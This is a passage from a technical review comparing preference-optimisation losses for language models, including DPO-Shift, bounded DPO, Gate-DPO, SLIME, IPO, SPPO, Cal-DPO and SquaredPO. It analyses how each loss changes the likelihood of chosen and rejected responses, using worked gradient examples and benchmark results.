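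The benchmark gains were small and uneven. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO, compared with 6.12 after DPO-Shift at f = 0.5, 6.74 at 0.9 and 6.44 at 0.95. Of the 16 settings reported, seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. The drop of 0.3 between the neighbouring f values of 0.9 and 0.95 suggests that much of the variation is noise.

DPO-Shift performed well more consistently in head-to-head comparisons when f was close to 1. The judge, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, considered which response was closer to a reference answer from the dataset. This criterion suits a method that keeps the chosen response likely.

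### Mixing the reference model into the rejected term

A constant factor still lets the rejected response lower the loss without limit. In bounded DPO, Cho and colleagues remove that possibility by replacing the rejected probability with a mixture:

mixture = λ × trained probability + (1 − λ) × reference probability

The rest of the loss is the same as in DPO. However unlikely the rejected response becomes, the mixture never drops below (1 − λ) times the reference probability. At λ = 0.5, the recommended value, the rejected response can therefore add at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the margin. At λ = 1 the loss is the same as DPO's, and at λ = 0 the rejected response drops out of the loss.

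With R for the rejected log-ratio, differentiating the loss gives

d_w/d_l = 1 + ((1 − λ)/λ) × e^(−R)

| Rejected log-ratio | Contribution to the margin | d_l as a share of d_w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| −3 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| −5 | 0.69 | 0.007 |

These values are for λ = 0.5. Nearly all the downward push is gone once the rejected response is about 20 times less likely than it was, which is a very small drop for a response of several hundred tokens.

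Cho and colleagues justify the bound by arguing that DPO's updates grow without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability contains a factor of 1/probability. But a network's weights affect the loss through log-probabilities, and the derivative with respect to the rejected log-probability never exceeds β in magnitude. The more convincing argument for the bound is that it changes where the loss is lowest.

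For a single pair, the loss is now lowest only when the chosen probability is 1 and the rejected one is 0. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, and β = 0.1. At λ = 0.5, bounded DPO gives a loss of 0.63 if the probabilities move to 0.9 and 0.01, and 0.78 if they fall to 0.04 and one in a million. DPO gives the second outcome the lower loss. Under bounded DPO, reducing the rejected probability below one in a million would hardly change the loss of 0.78.

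The paper also proves a lower bound on the chosen probability. If the loss never rises above its starting value, then

chosen probability ≥ (1 − λ) × its reference probability

The proof assumes that the loss is no higher than at the start, so the chosen probability divided by the mixture is at least as large as it was initially. The mixture is at least 1 − λ times its initial value, so the same is true of the chosen probability. At λ = 0.5, the chosen log-probability can fall by at most 0.69, which is a tight limit for a long response.

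The guarantee covers one pair whose own loss falls steadily. Real training lowers the average loss over thousands of pairs, and the loss on any one pair can still rise. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the rejected response's probability falls.

The formula suggests that the ratio rises as the rejected response becomes less likely, until it reaches the upper edge of the disentanglement band. At that point, the rejected response's likelihood would stop changing and only the chosen response's would rise. If the rejected response became even less likely, the ratio would pass the edge and training would make that response more likely again. With DPO-Positive, the ratio instead hovers around the lower edge.

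In the worked example, the upper edge is 1.875. With λ = 0.9, the rejected log-ratio would settle at about −2.1. With λ = 0.5, the starting ratio of 2 is too high, so the rejected log-ratio would rise slightly, to about +0.13. If the cosine between the gradients were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the rejected log-ratio would settle at about −2.6. This calculation holds the gradients fixed and ignores other pairs, but it indicates that bounded DPO suppresses the rejected response only mildly unless the two responses are nearly independent.

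### Bounded DPO's experiments

On the toy task with four prompts and four responses per prompt, bounded DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, without making untrained responses more likely as DPO and DPO-Positive did. DPO drove the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero.

In the 100-epoch run on 1% of UltraFeedback, bounded DPO again made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The changes were relatively small, as with DPO-Positive. Bounded DPO had the lowest KL divergence from the reference model, at 177, followed by DPO-Positive at 240. The combined probability of the two responses stayed high under bounded DPO but declined under DPO. Bounded DPO also gave the only correct answer to X² + 3 = 12, although one line of its working was wrong.

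The scores after ordinary training were as follows.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO+NLL | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO came first in every column, and it beat DPO on the smaller model at every λ that Cho and colleagues tested. This consistency is encouraging, but the leads over the runner-up are at most one point and come from single runs, and the researchers picked the best learning rate and number of epochs for each method. IFEval has only 541 instructions, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

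### A gate for each pair

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, argue that the push against rejected responses does most of its damage after those responses have become improbable. Lowering their probability further contributes little to preference learning and shifts probability to the outputs that are already most likely. Their method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against improbable rejected responses and leaves it nearly unchanged for the others.

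For every rejected response they compute a statistic s from the probabilities that the current model gives to its tokens. In the sequence-level version, s is the geometric mean of these probabilities. In the token-level version it is their 10th percentile, which can detect a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise likely response. The gate is

g = σ(α × (s − τ))

and the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (chosen log-ratio − g × rejected log-ratio))

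Each training step treats g as a constant, so it can't lower the loss by changing g. As in DPO-Shift, d_l becomes g × d_w, but here g differs between pairs and changes as the model trains.

Both versions use a steepness α of 50. The threshold τ, at which the gate is half closed, is 0.10 for sequences and 0.005 for tokens. The sequence-level gate keeps 99% of the push against a rejected response with a geometric mean of 0.2, 50% at 0.1 and 8% at 0.05.

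The gate can't fall below σ(−ατ), because s can't go below zero. This minimum is 0.7% for the sequence-level version and 43.8% for the token-level one. The ratio d_w/d_l can therefore reach about 150 at the sequence level but only 2.3 at the token level.

In the worked example, the rejected response stops falling when g reaches 0.53. The sequence-level gate reaches that value at a geometric mean of about 0.103. Like bounded DPO, this gate has a resting point at the upper edge of the band, but the position depends mainly on the response's absolute probability rather than its distance from the reference model. If the cosine were 0.5, g would have to drop to 0.33. The token-level gate can't go that low, so the rejected response would keep falling under it.

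The gate also affects the sigmoid factor. When the rejected log-ratio is negative, shrinking it reduces the margin inside the loss, so the loss flattens out later. For a pair with log-ratios of −5 (chosen) and −15 (rejected) and β = 0.1, DPO's sigmoid factor is 0.27. With g = 0.5 it is 0.44, which makes the upward push on the chosen response about 1.6 times as strong. Mouiche and Bahi found that this factor declined more slowly with either gate than under DPO in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, it fell by 43.5% under DPO and by about 25% with a gate.

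Huang and colleagues' ACPO (2026) is a related method for models that take images as well as text. According to Mouiche and Bahi, it also scales down the rejected term during training to counter likelihood displacement, but it bases the scaling on a measure of complexity and a target, whereas Gate-DPO uses the rejected response's current probability.

### The comparison on Pythia-410M

Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH for five epochs, with and without gates. They also added the gates to DPO-Shift, IPO, Cal-DPO, and Ren and Sutherland's recipe, which runs SFT on both responses first. IPO and Cal-DPO both aim for finite targets. The table shows average changes in log-probability on held-out data, relative to the SFT model. The unrelated texts include answers to other prompts, scrambled responses and random words.

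| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO, sequence gate | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| DPO, token gate | +1.30 | −7.60 | 8.90 | −3.86 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | 14.81 | −25.07 |
| DPO-Shift, sequence gate | +1.23 | −7.25 | 8.47 | −1.65 |
| DPO-Shift, token gate | +1.58 | −7.29 | 8.87 | −3.37 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
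| IPO, sequence gate | +0.96 | −6.46 | 7.43 | −1.46 |
| IPO, token gate | +1.22 | −6.69 | 7.91 | −2.76 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Cal-DPO, sequence gate | +1.51 | −5.64 | 7.15 | −1.04 |
| Cal-DPO, token gate | +1.61 | −5.61 | 7.22 | −2.06 |
| SFT on both, then DPO | −12.20 | −23.26 | 8.86 | −20.27 |
| SFT on both, sequence gate | −5.42 | −16.87 | 11.45 | −11.57 |
| SFT on both, token gate | +1.15 | −7.04 | 8.20 | −1.96 |

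Under DPO, the log-probability of the model's top output rose by 5.85 while all the other values in the table fell, as expected from the squeezing effect. The paper's plots show probability concentrating much less on the top output with gating, but the paper gives a number only for DPO.

Gating made the chosen response more likely instead of less likely, while the rejected one still became less likely. On a geometric average, the model with the sequence-level gate was about 3 times as likely as before to write the chosen response and about 1,500 times less likely to write the rejected one. Under DPO, the chosen response became about 150,000 times less likely and the rejected one about 280 billion times less likely. In log-probability, the chosen response therefore ended 13 nats higher with the gate than without it and the rejected one 19 nats higher, which made the margin between them 6 nats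 smaller.

The last column makes DPO's heavier suppression look less valuable. Under DPO, the likelihood of unrelated text fell slightly more than that of the rejected responses, so most of the fall in the rejected responses may have come from a general decline that had little to do with their faults. With the sequence-level gate, rejected responses fell by about 6 units more than unrelated text. This comparison is rough, because the texts differ in length and initial likelihood, but it favours gating.

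It is less clear that the gate itself caused the improvement over DPO. IPO without a gate reached the same margin as DPO with the sequence-level gate, 8.48, and its two responses were both only about 2 units lower. Cal-DPO moved both responses in the intended directions without a gate. Much of the improvement may therefore come from stopping at a smaller margin. A comparison with an earlier DPO checkpoint with a margin of about 8.5 would help separate the effect of the gate from that of the smaller margin.

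Some of the numbers don't agree. The margin for SFT on both responses followed by DPO should be 11.06, given the two changes beside it, and the paper's text gives the fall in other responses under DPO as 24.76 instead of 27.55. More importantly, a separate test of different thresholds, with the same stated amount of training, reports a change for chosen responses of −4.84 under DPO and +3.50 under the sequence-level gate. The direction is the same in both experiments, but the sizes are clearly not precise.

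Gating also made the chosen response more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The largest improvement was for Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, from −7.33 to +11.82. Such a large rise could also make the rejected response more likely, but this comparison covers only the chosen responses.

### An anchor and a floor

SLIME is the most elaborate of the four designs. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, use no reference model and combine three terms:

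- An anchor, which is an NLL term on the chosen response with a weight of 0.1.
- A floor under the rejected response, which penalises each token by 0.1 × softplus(−log P(token) − 1.25)^2.5, averaged over the tokens. The function softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x) is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large positive x.
- A preference term, max(0, 1.5 − Δ) × σ(−2.5 × (Δ − 1)), where Δ is the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one.

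The paper's description of the method uses total log-probabilities, while its gradient analysis divides them by length. The calculations below follow the gradient analysis, so Δ is a difference per token.

The preference term pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. The weight is about 1.2 at Δ = 0 and 0.8 at Δ = 1, and becomes zero once Δ reaches 1.5. At that point, a typical chosen token is about 4.5 times as likely as a typical rejected one.

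The floor pushes rejected tokens up, more strongly as they become less likely:

| Probability of the rejected token | Upward push from the floor |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.02 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.51 |

The floor outweighs the preference term for tokens with a probability below about 0.016 at Δ = 0, and below about 0.03 at Δ = 1. SLIME's loss therefore pushes likely rejected tokens down and very unlikely ones up, whereas DPO-Shift, bounded DPO and Gate-DPO only reduce the downward push.

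If Δ exceeds 1.5, the preference term switches off, leaving only the anchor and the floor, which both push upwards. A rejected token with a probability of 0.1 then gets an upward push of 0.29, compared with 0.1 for the chosen response, so the gap can shrink until the preference term switches on again.

Afanasyev and Iov tested SLIME on three small models. They ran SFT on a third of UltraFeedback and preference training on the rest.

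| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME had the best score in five of the six rows. DPO beat it on Arena-Hard with Llama3.2-3B, and SLIME's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard with Qwen3-4B is well within the error range of about two points.

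The researchers also removed one part at a time when training Gemma3-4B. Removing the anchor caused the largest drop in MT-Bench score, from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing the floor lowered the score to 5.74. Changing the floor's exponent from 2.5 to 2 lowered it to 5.76, and changing the exponent to 3 lowered it to 5.66, about the same as removing the floor. The method may need a very precise exponent, but more likely scores vary by several tenths of a point for other reasons, so the evidence for the floor is weak.

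Afanasyev and Iov take SimPO's poor scores as evidence that it makes good responses less likely, and credit SLIME with preventing this. But they report only benchmark scores, not log-probabilities for either response. SLIME may well raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, but these experiments don't test whether it does.

### How much suppression is enough

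These papers define success differently. Cho and colleagues want the probability of the rejected response to approach zero, which is the optimum in their theorem. Yang and colleagues accept small reductions in the margin. Afanasyev and Iov want to keep rejected tokens from becoming too improbable, since rejected responses often contain correct grammar and partly valid reasoning.

Mouiche and Bahi go furthest in limiting the push against the rejected response. For each model, they select as best the gated run whose rejected log-probability changed least. This is a poor criterion, because a model that had learned nothing would meet it perfectly. Elsewhere they use a much better test, defining a successful threshold as one that raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one.

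The two standards conflict on LLaMA-7B. DPO lowered the rejected response there by 0.88 and the chosen one by only 0.06, so there was little decline in the chosen response to correct. The sequence-level gate lowered the rejected response by 0.41, while the token-level gate raised it by 0.08. The paper selects the token-level result as the best, although it fails the directional test. After SFT on both responses, the token-level gate raised the rejected response by 2.17.

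Mouiche and Bahi explain these rises by gradient entanglement. The gate weakens the direct push on the rejected response but not the upward pull from the chosen response's update, so the rejected response can become more likely overall. This means the gate has taken the ratio past the upper edge of the band. Their explanation is probably right, but a gate would ideally avoid this joint rise in both responses.

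The first of their two arguments for weaker suppression is that pushing an already improbable response further down gains little. This is surely true for the exact wording of a long response. A model that gives a response a log-probability of −200 will never write it, so lowering the figure to −226 makes no difference that a user could notice. It matters more whether the model also becomes less likely to write other responses with the same fault, which the log-probability of one response doesn't measure.

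The threshold is also not very low. A geometric mean of 0.10 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, and in the DPO-Shift experiments even the chosen responses had a perplexity of 19 after DPO. In the threshold test on Pythia-410M, the gates were active for 40% to 47% of examples, so they weaken the push on a large share of ordinary rejected responses.

The second part of the defence is that pushing the rejected response down further also lowers the probability of other outputs. The large fall in the probability of unrelated text under DPO supports this, as does a small classifier in which pushing down an unlikely class concentrated probability on the most likely one. But a model doesn't need to keep scrambled sentences or answers to other prompts likely. The fall in the chosen response's probability is better evidence of harm, because that response is a plausible answer to the prompt.

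A direct test of quality would help, but the one in the paper is small. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to 30 UltraFeedback prompts and chose whichever was closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated model won more than half the time in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. With 30 prompts, chance alone gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the comparisons share prompts and models, so they aren't 32 independent successes. (Each comparison ran twice, but neither end of the range corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 60.)

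Many answers from both models were also poor. When asked to describe the sea from a beach, the DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. GPT-5.4 still chose that answer over the gated model's, which was about building a 3D model from a photograph.

Weaker suppression makes the most sense when the rejected response is only slightly worse than the chosen one and shares most of its content, because sharply lowering its probability then mainly suppresses text the model should keep. It is hardest to justify when the rejected response is dangerous, because a gate based on probability weakens the push against unlikely weapon instructions just as it does against an unlikely but harmless summary. Mouiche and Bahi leave the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work. An experiment like Razin and colleagues' refusal test would show whether a gated model still learns to avoid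 unsafe answers that differ from those in its training pairs.

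## Giving each response a finite target

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it keeps pushing the two responses in every pair apart throughout training, even if only weakly. A squared loss stops this push at a target value. IPO sets a target for the margin, while SPPO and Cal-DPO set one for each response.

### A target for the margin

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO can keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses without limit because of the way it treats labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, if annotators always prefer one response to another, the difference between the two rewards must be infinite. The optimal model then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is. Annotators rarely agree so completely, but when each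 pair has only one or two labels, a response that 80% of people would prefer can easily appear to be everyone's choice.

They suggest that the older method suffers less from this because its separate reward model underfits. The rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection.

IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation) rewards a response for its probability of winning a comparison. That probability can't exceed 1, so with a KL penalty of strength τ, no margin in the best solution exceeds 1/τ. The loss for one pair is

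loss = (margin − 1/(2τ))²

The target is half of 1/τ because the derivation counts each pair in both orders, with a target of 1/τ in one order and 0 in the other. The sum of the two squared errors is lowest halfway between the two targets.

Like DPO, IPO gives the two responses' gradients equal weight, so its updates have the same direction as DPO's until the margin reaches the target. In the worked example, where the gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8, the chosen log-probability falls by about 0.24 for every 1 that the margin gains. IPO limits this fall by stopping early, but doesn't reverse it. A margin of 5 lowers the chosen log-probability by about 1.2, while a margin of 50 would lower it by about 12.

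*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also points out that IPO's loss keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near its reference value, but not the probabilities themselves. Azar and colleagues prove that their loss has a single minimum, which would determine every probability. But the theorem assumes data that compare all the responses the reference model can write, and a dataset with one pair per prompt compares far fewer.

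A finite margin can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is relative to the reference model, which may favour the rejected response. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen one, and the target is 5, the loss reaches zero while the rejected response is still about 150 times as likely.

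### A target for each response

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, which trains a model over several rounds on its own responses. In each round, the model writes five responses to every prompt, and a small preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. In theory, the update should multiply each response's probability by exp(η × win rate) and divide by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. The log-ratio of new to old probability should therefore be η × win rate − log Z.

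Wu and colleagues replace log Z with η/2, whereas DPO and IPO cancel Z. Each response then has the target η × (win rate − 1/2), so responses that win more than half the time should become more likely, and those that win less often should become less likely.

For a single pair with a certain label, the loss is

loss = (W − T)² + (R + T)², with T = η/2

where W and R are the chosen and rejected log-ratios.

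Cal-DPO, from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, adds the same two squares to a preference loss:

loss = −log σ(margin) + (W − T)² + (R + T)², with T = 1/(2β)

The reasoning is that a response's log-ratio should match its true reward divided by β. When only the preference between two responses is known, the rewards are set to 1/2 for the preferred response and −1/2 for the rejected one.

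Differentiating gives the incentive coefficients, with s for σ(−margin).

| Loss | d_w | d_l | Where the pushes reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 2 × (target − margin) | Same as d_w | Both at the target margin |
| SPPO, certain label | 2 × (T − W) | 2 × (T + R) | Chosen at W = T, rejected at R = −T |
| Cal-DPO | 2 × (T − W) + s | 2 × (T + R) + s | Almost the same as SPPO |

Above T, the loss pushes the chosen response back down. Below −T, it pushes the rejected response back up.

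Separate targets also correct the ratio d_w/d_l during training. If both responses fall, d_w grows and d_l shrinks, which shifts the weight towards the chosen response. In the worked example with T = 5, SPPO starts with a ratio of 1, like DPO, so both responses fall at first, but the chosen response falls by only 0.08 before the ratio reaches the lower edge of the disentanglement band. The chosen response then rises while the rejected one keeps falling, and the ratio levels off at about 1.65, well inside the band. With fixed gradients and small steps, the ratio ends up inside the band for any positive cosine below 1.

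### The same pair under IPO and Cal-DPO

Suppose both responses in a pair have already become less likely, with log-ratios of −5 for the chosen one and −15 for the rejected one, a margin of 10. With τ = 0.05, IPO's target margin is also 10. With β = 0.1, Cal-DPO's targets are +5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one, which are also 10 apart.

Under IPO, the loss is zero, so the pair produces no update. The chosen response stays about 150 times less likely than in the reference model.

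Under Cal-DPO, each response is 10 below its target and the loss is about 200. The coefficients are d_w = 20 and d_l = −20, so the loss pushes both responses up. With the gradients of the worked example, the next step raises the chosen log-probability by 44 and the rejected one by 69 per unit of learning rate, so the margin shrinks at first. If training continues in small steps with the gradients fixed, the pair moves as follows.

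| Stage | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −5 | −15 | 10 |
| Rejected response first reaches its target | +1.8 | −5 | 6.8 |
| Rejected response at its highest | +3.1 | −4.0 | 7.0 |
| End | +5 | −5 | 10 |

Cal-DPO corrects the joint fall in the two responses' likelihoods, but it also makes the rejected response about 22,000 times more likely than it was when the correction began. That is fine if the rejected response is a slightly clumsy summary, but it would be worrying if it were an answer the model should never give.

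### Targets that training cannot reach

Both papers used targets much further from zero than ±5. Xiao and colleagues tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 and give 0.001 as their setting, which puts the targets at ±500. They found that a small β usually worked better. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000. They count a response's comparison with itself as a tie, so with five samples no win rate can exceed 0.9, and the targets lie within ±400.

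A chosen response that starts at a log-probability of −120 can rise by at most 120, so it can never reach the target of +500. The push on it never reverses, and the correction of the ratio becomes very weak. For log-ratios of −5 and −15, a T of 500 gives a ratio of 1.04. In the worked example, the chosen response falls by about 8 before it starts to rise, 100 times as far as with T = 5. Cal-DPO's preference term also becomes negligible, because it adds at most 1 to coefficients of about 1,000, so on a single pair Cal-DPO at this setting is almost the same loss as SPPO.

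Even so, Cal-DPO moved both responses in the intended directions when Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR. The rejected response's log-ratio fell under both DPO and Cal-DPO, while the chosen response's dropped below zero under DPO and kept rising under Cal-DPO. On Pythia-410M, Mouiche and Bahi also found that Cal-DPO separated the two responses, while IPO lowered both.

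Xiao and colleagues' result is hard to explain by the targets alone, because the coefficients are nearly equal. Another difference from DPO may matter more. DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks as the margin grows, whereas the gradient of a squared loss with distant targets stays almost constant, which changes the relative weight of the pairs in a batch. An experiment that varied T and tracked both log-probabilities would help to settle this.

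Cal-DPO also did well on benchmarks. On GSM8K, the Zephyr model scored 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO, 27.1% after IPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. CPO, which supports only the chosen response, came close at 33.1%.

Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with repeated rounds of DPO and IPO, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval columns give win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

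| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | GSM8K after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.11% | – | – | 41.93% |
| DPO | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 32.30% |
| IPO | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 37.45% |
| SPPO | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 42.68% |

IPO got worse from round to round on AlpacaEval even though its margin target is finite, so a finite margin target was not enough here. Estimated win rates could account for part of SPPO's lead, since the other two losses treated each verdict as certain. The benchmarks don't show how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses changed. For SPPO, that evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues' TL;DR runs, in which the chosen log-probability rose and the rejected one fell.

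### Replacing the KL penalty

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) starts from the penalty in the original reinforcement learning problem. An f-divergence measures how far the trained model is from the reference model by averaging f(t) over the reference model's responses, where t is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL penalty is the case f(t) = t log t.

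The derivation of DPO also works for many other functions f, and the resulting loss uses the slope f′(t) in place of DPO's log-ratio. Earlier work required f to be convex, but Pipano and colleagues show that this is unnecessary. When f′(t) has a limit as t goes to zero, the derivation works if and only if that limit is minus infinity, which ensures that the best model never gives a response a probability of zero.

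Their condition for resisting displacement is that f is lowest at t = 1 or above. This matters because the same loss can also be derived from a second, less sensible problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the training data. A model can then reduce its penalty by moving each of those responses to the ratio where f is lowest, and give any probability this frees to unseen responses without penalty.

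For KL, f is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every training response, then all the training responses, including the chosen one, end at or below 0.37 times their reference probability. χPO, an earlier method, uses a different f that is lowest at 0.57. Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is lowest at exactly 1.

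This condition is necessary in the second problem but not sufficient. A ratio of 0.37 is a fall of only 1 in log-probability, and the full fall depends on how much better the best unseen response is. If that response's reward exceeds the chosen response's by 10β, the optimal chosen log-ratio is −11 under KL and about −1.7 under SquaredPO. Moving the penalty's lowest point to 1 removes the fall that the penalty itself encourages, but not the incentive to shift probability to a better response.

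In terms of the two log-ratios, the SquaredPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β × W × e^(−W) − β × R × e^(−R))

Pipano and colleagues describe this as DPO with a β that adapts to each response. When the chosen response becomes less likely, its β grows, which should pull it back towards the reference model. But the rejected response's β grows too, and grows more if that response's likelihood has fallen further.

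Early flattening of the loss may therefore explain more of why the method limits changes to the log-ratios. At the paper's setting of β = 0.01, if the chosen response's log-ratio hasn't changed, the push on the rejected response grows to about 70 times its starting strength at a log-ratio of −3.5, then collapses. By −5.5, the push on each response is below 1% of its starting strength. DPO's push would fall that low only at a margin of more than 500.

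SquaredPO also has an implicit target. The term W × e^(−W), where W is a response's log-ratio to the reference model, is largest at W = 1. The loss therefore pushes the chosen response up only until it is e (about 2.7) times as likely as in the reference model, then pushes it down. The same turning point is a flaw for the rejected response, because the loss weakly pushes that response further up if its log-ratio exceeds 1.

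### SquaredPO's experiments

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs, using settings standard for DPO. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the original model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that long DPO training caused, but with a win rate of 51%, it hardly improved on the untrained model. Part of its robustness may come from changing the model less. After one epoch, the three methods scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

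The chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, though by less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Among chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%. This is good evidence that SquaredPO stops the steady decline. But the test tracks only chosen log-ratios, so it doesn't measure how much less SquaredPO suppresses the rejected responses.

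### What the targets cost

A close target limits how far both responses can move in the intended directions. With T = 5, the loss pushes the chosen response down once it becomes more than about 150 times as likely, and pushes the rejected response up once it becomes more than about 150 times less likely. For a 100-token demonstration, a 150-fold increase raises the probability of each token by only about 5%, which is very little if the model is supposed to imitate the demonstration. Distant targets remove these limits, but they also weaken the correction that stops a joint fall. The two targets needn't be symmetric, so a developer could place the rejected target further away for unsafe responses.

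The number of responses that can rise is also limited, because probabilities sum to 1. If each response in a group becomes about 150 times as likely, their total probability under the reference model must have been at most 0.7%. A good answer that is already likely under the reference model cannot rise that much.

SPPO trains on the model's own responses, whose win rates average one half, so their targets average zero. But the average log-ratio of responses sampled from the reference model is negative whenever the trained model differs from it, so the model can't meet all the targets at once. This happens because SPPO replaces log Z with η/2, which is too low unless every response wins exactly half the time. Suppose η = 1,000 and a model's responses have a strict ranking from best to worst. Then log Z is about 993, and a response that wins 90% of its comparisons has an exact target of −93,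 but SPPO sets the target at +400. The approximation therefore causes the upward push on most chosen responses, and the exact update would lower many of them.

Shared weights can stop the model from reaching its targets even when there is enough probability. Wu and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that the model can fit the targets exactly. In the worked example, raising the cosine between the two responses' gradients from 0.8 to 0.99 makes the final approach to the targets about 20 times slower. If the gradients are parallel, the two log-probabilities can only rise or fall together. With T = 5, the SPPO loss is then lowest when both fall slightly, to log-ratios of −0.8 and −1.2.

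One way to address this problem is to let the targets depend on the pair. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts how far SPPO's win rates lie from one half according to how similar the two responses are in meaning. Setting closer targets for similar responses would require less separation in the cases where the weights allow the least, although similarity in meaning is only a rough guide to the angle between the gradients.

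## Separate losses and automatic rebalancing

Cal-DPO and SPPO give each response its own target. KTO, DDRO and the DIL family also score the chosen and rejected responses in separate terms, but without finite targets. Separate terms can specify whether each log-probability should rise or fall. But both depend on the same weights, so an update can still move them in the same direction. Reward calibration addresses this by measuring the gradients during training and adjusting the balance between raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one.

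### Scoring each response on its own

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) and DDRO (direct density ratio optimisation) use data in which each response has its own label, good or bad, so the responses needn't come in pairs. The DIL losses come from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy demonstrations. DDRO and DIL both build on density ratio estimation, a branch of statistics for estimating how many times more likely something is under one distribution than under another.

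The table gives the losses for one pair as Chen and colleagues write them, but omits constants and sets KTO's two weights to 1. W and R are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The last three columns use the three patterns that had the same DPO loss of 0.313: separated movement (W = +2, R = −8), a joint fall (W = −5, R = −15) and a joint rise (W = +15, R = +5).

| Loss | Formula | Start | Separated | Joint fall | Joint rise |
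|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | σ(−W) + σ(R) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DIL-BCE | log(1 + e^(−W)) + log(1 + e^R) | 1.39 | 0.13 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| DIL-UKL | −W + e^R | 1.00 | −2.00 | 5.00 | 133 |
| DIL-LSIF | −e^W + e^(2R)/2 | −0.50 | −7.39 | −0.01 | −3.3 million |
| DDRO | −W − log(2 − e^R) | 0 | −2.69 | 4.31 | Undefined |

Four of the five losses are lowest when the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, which DPO does not require. The exception is DIL-LSIF, whose reward for making the chosen response more likely grows exponentially and can outweigh the penalty for almost any rise in the rejected response's likelihood.

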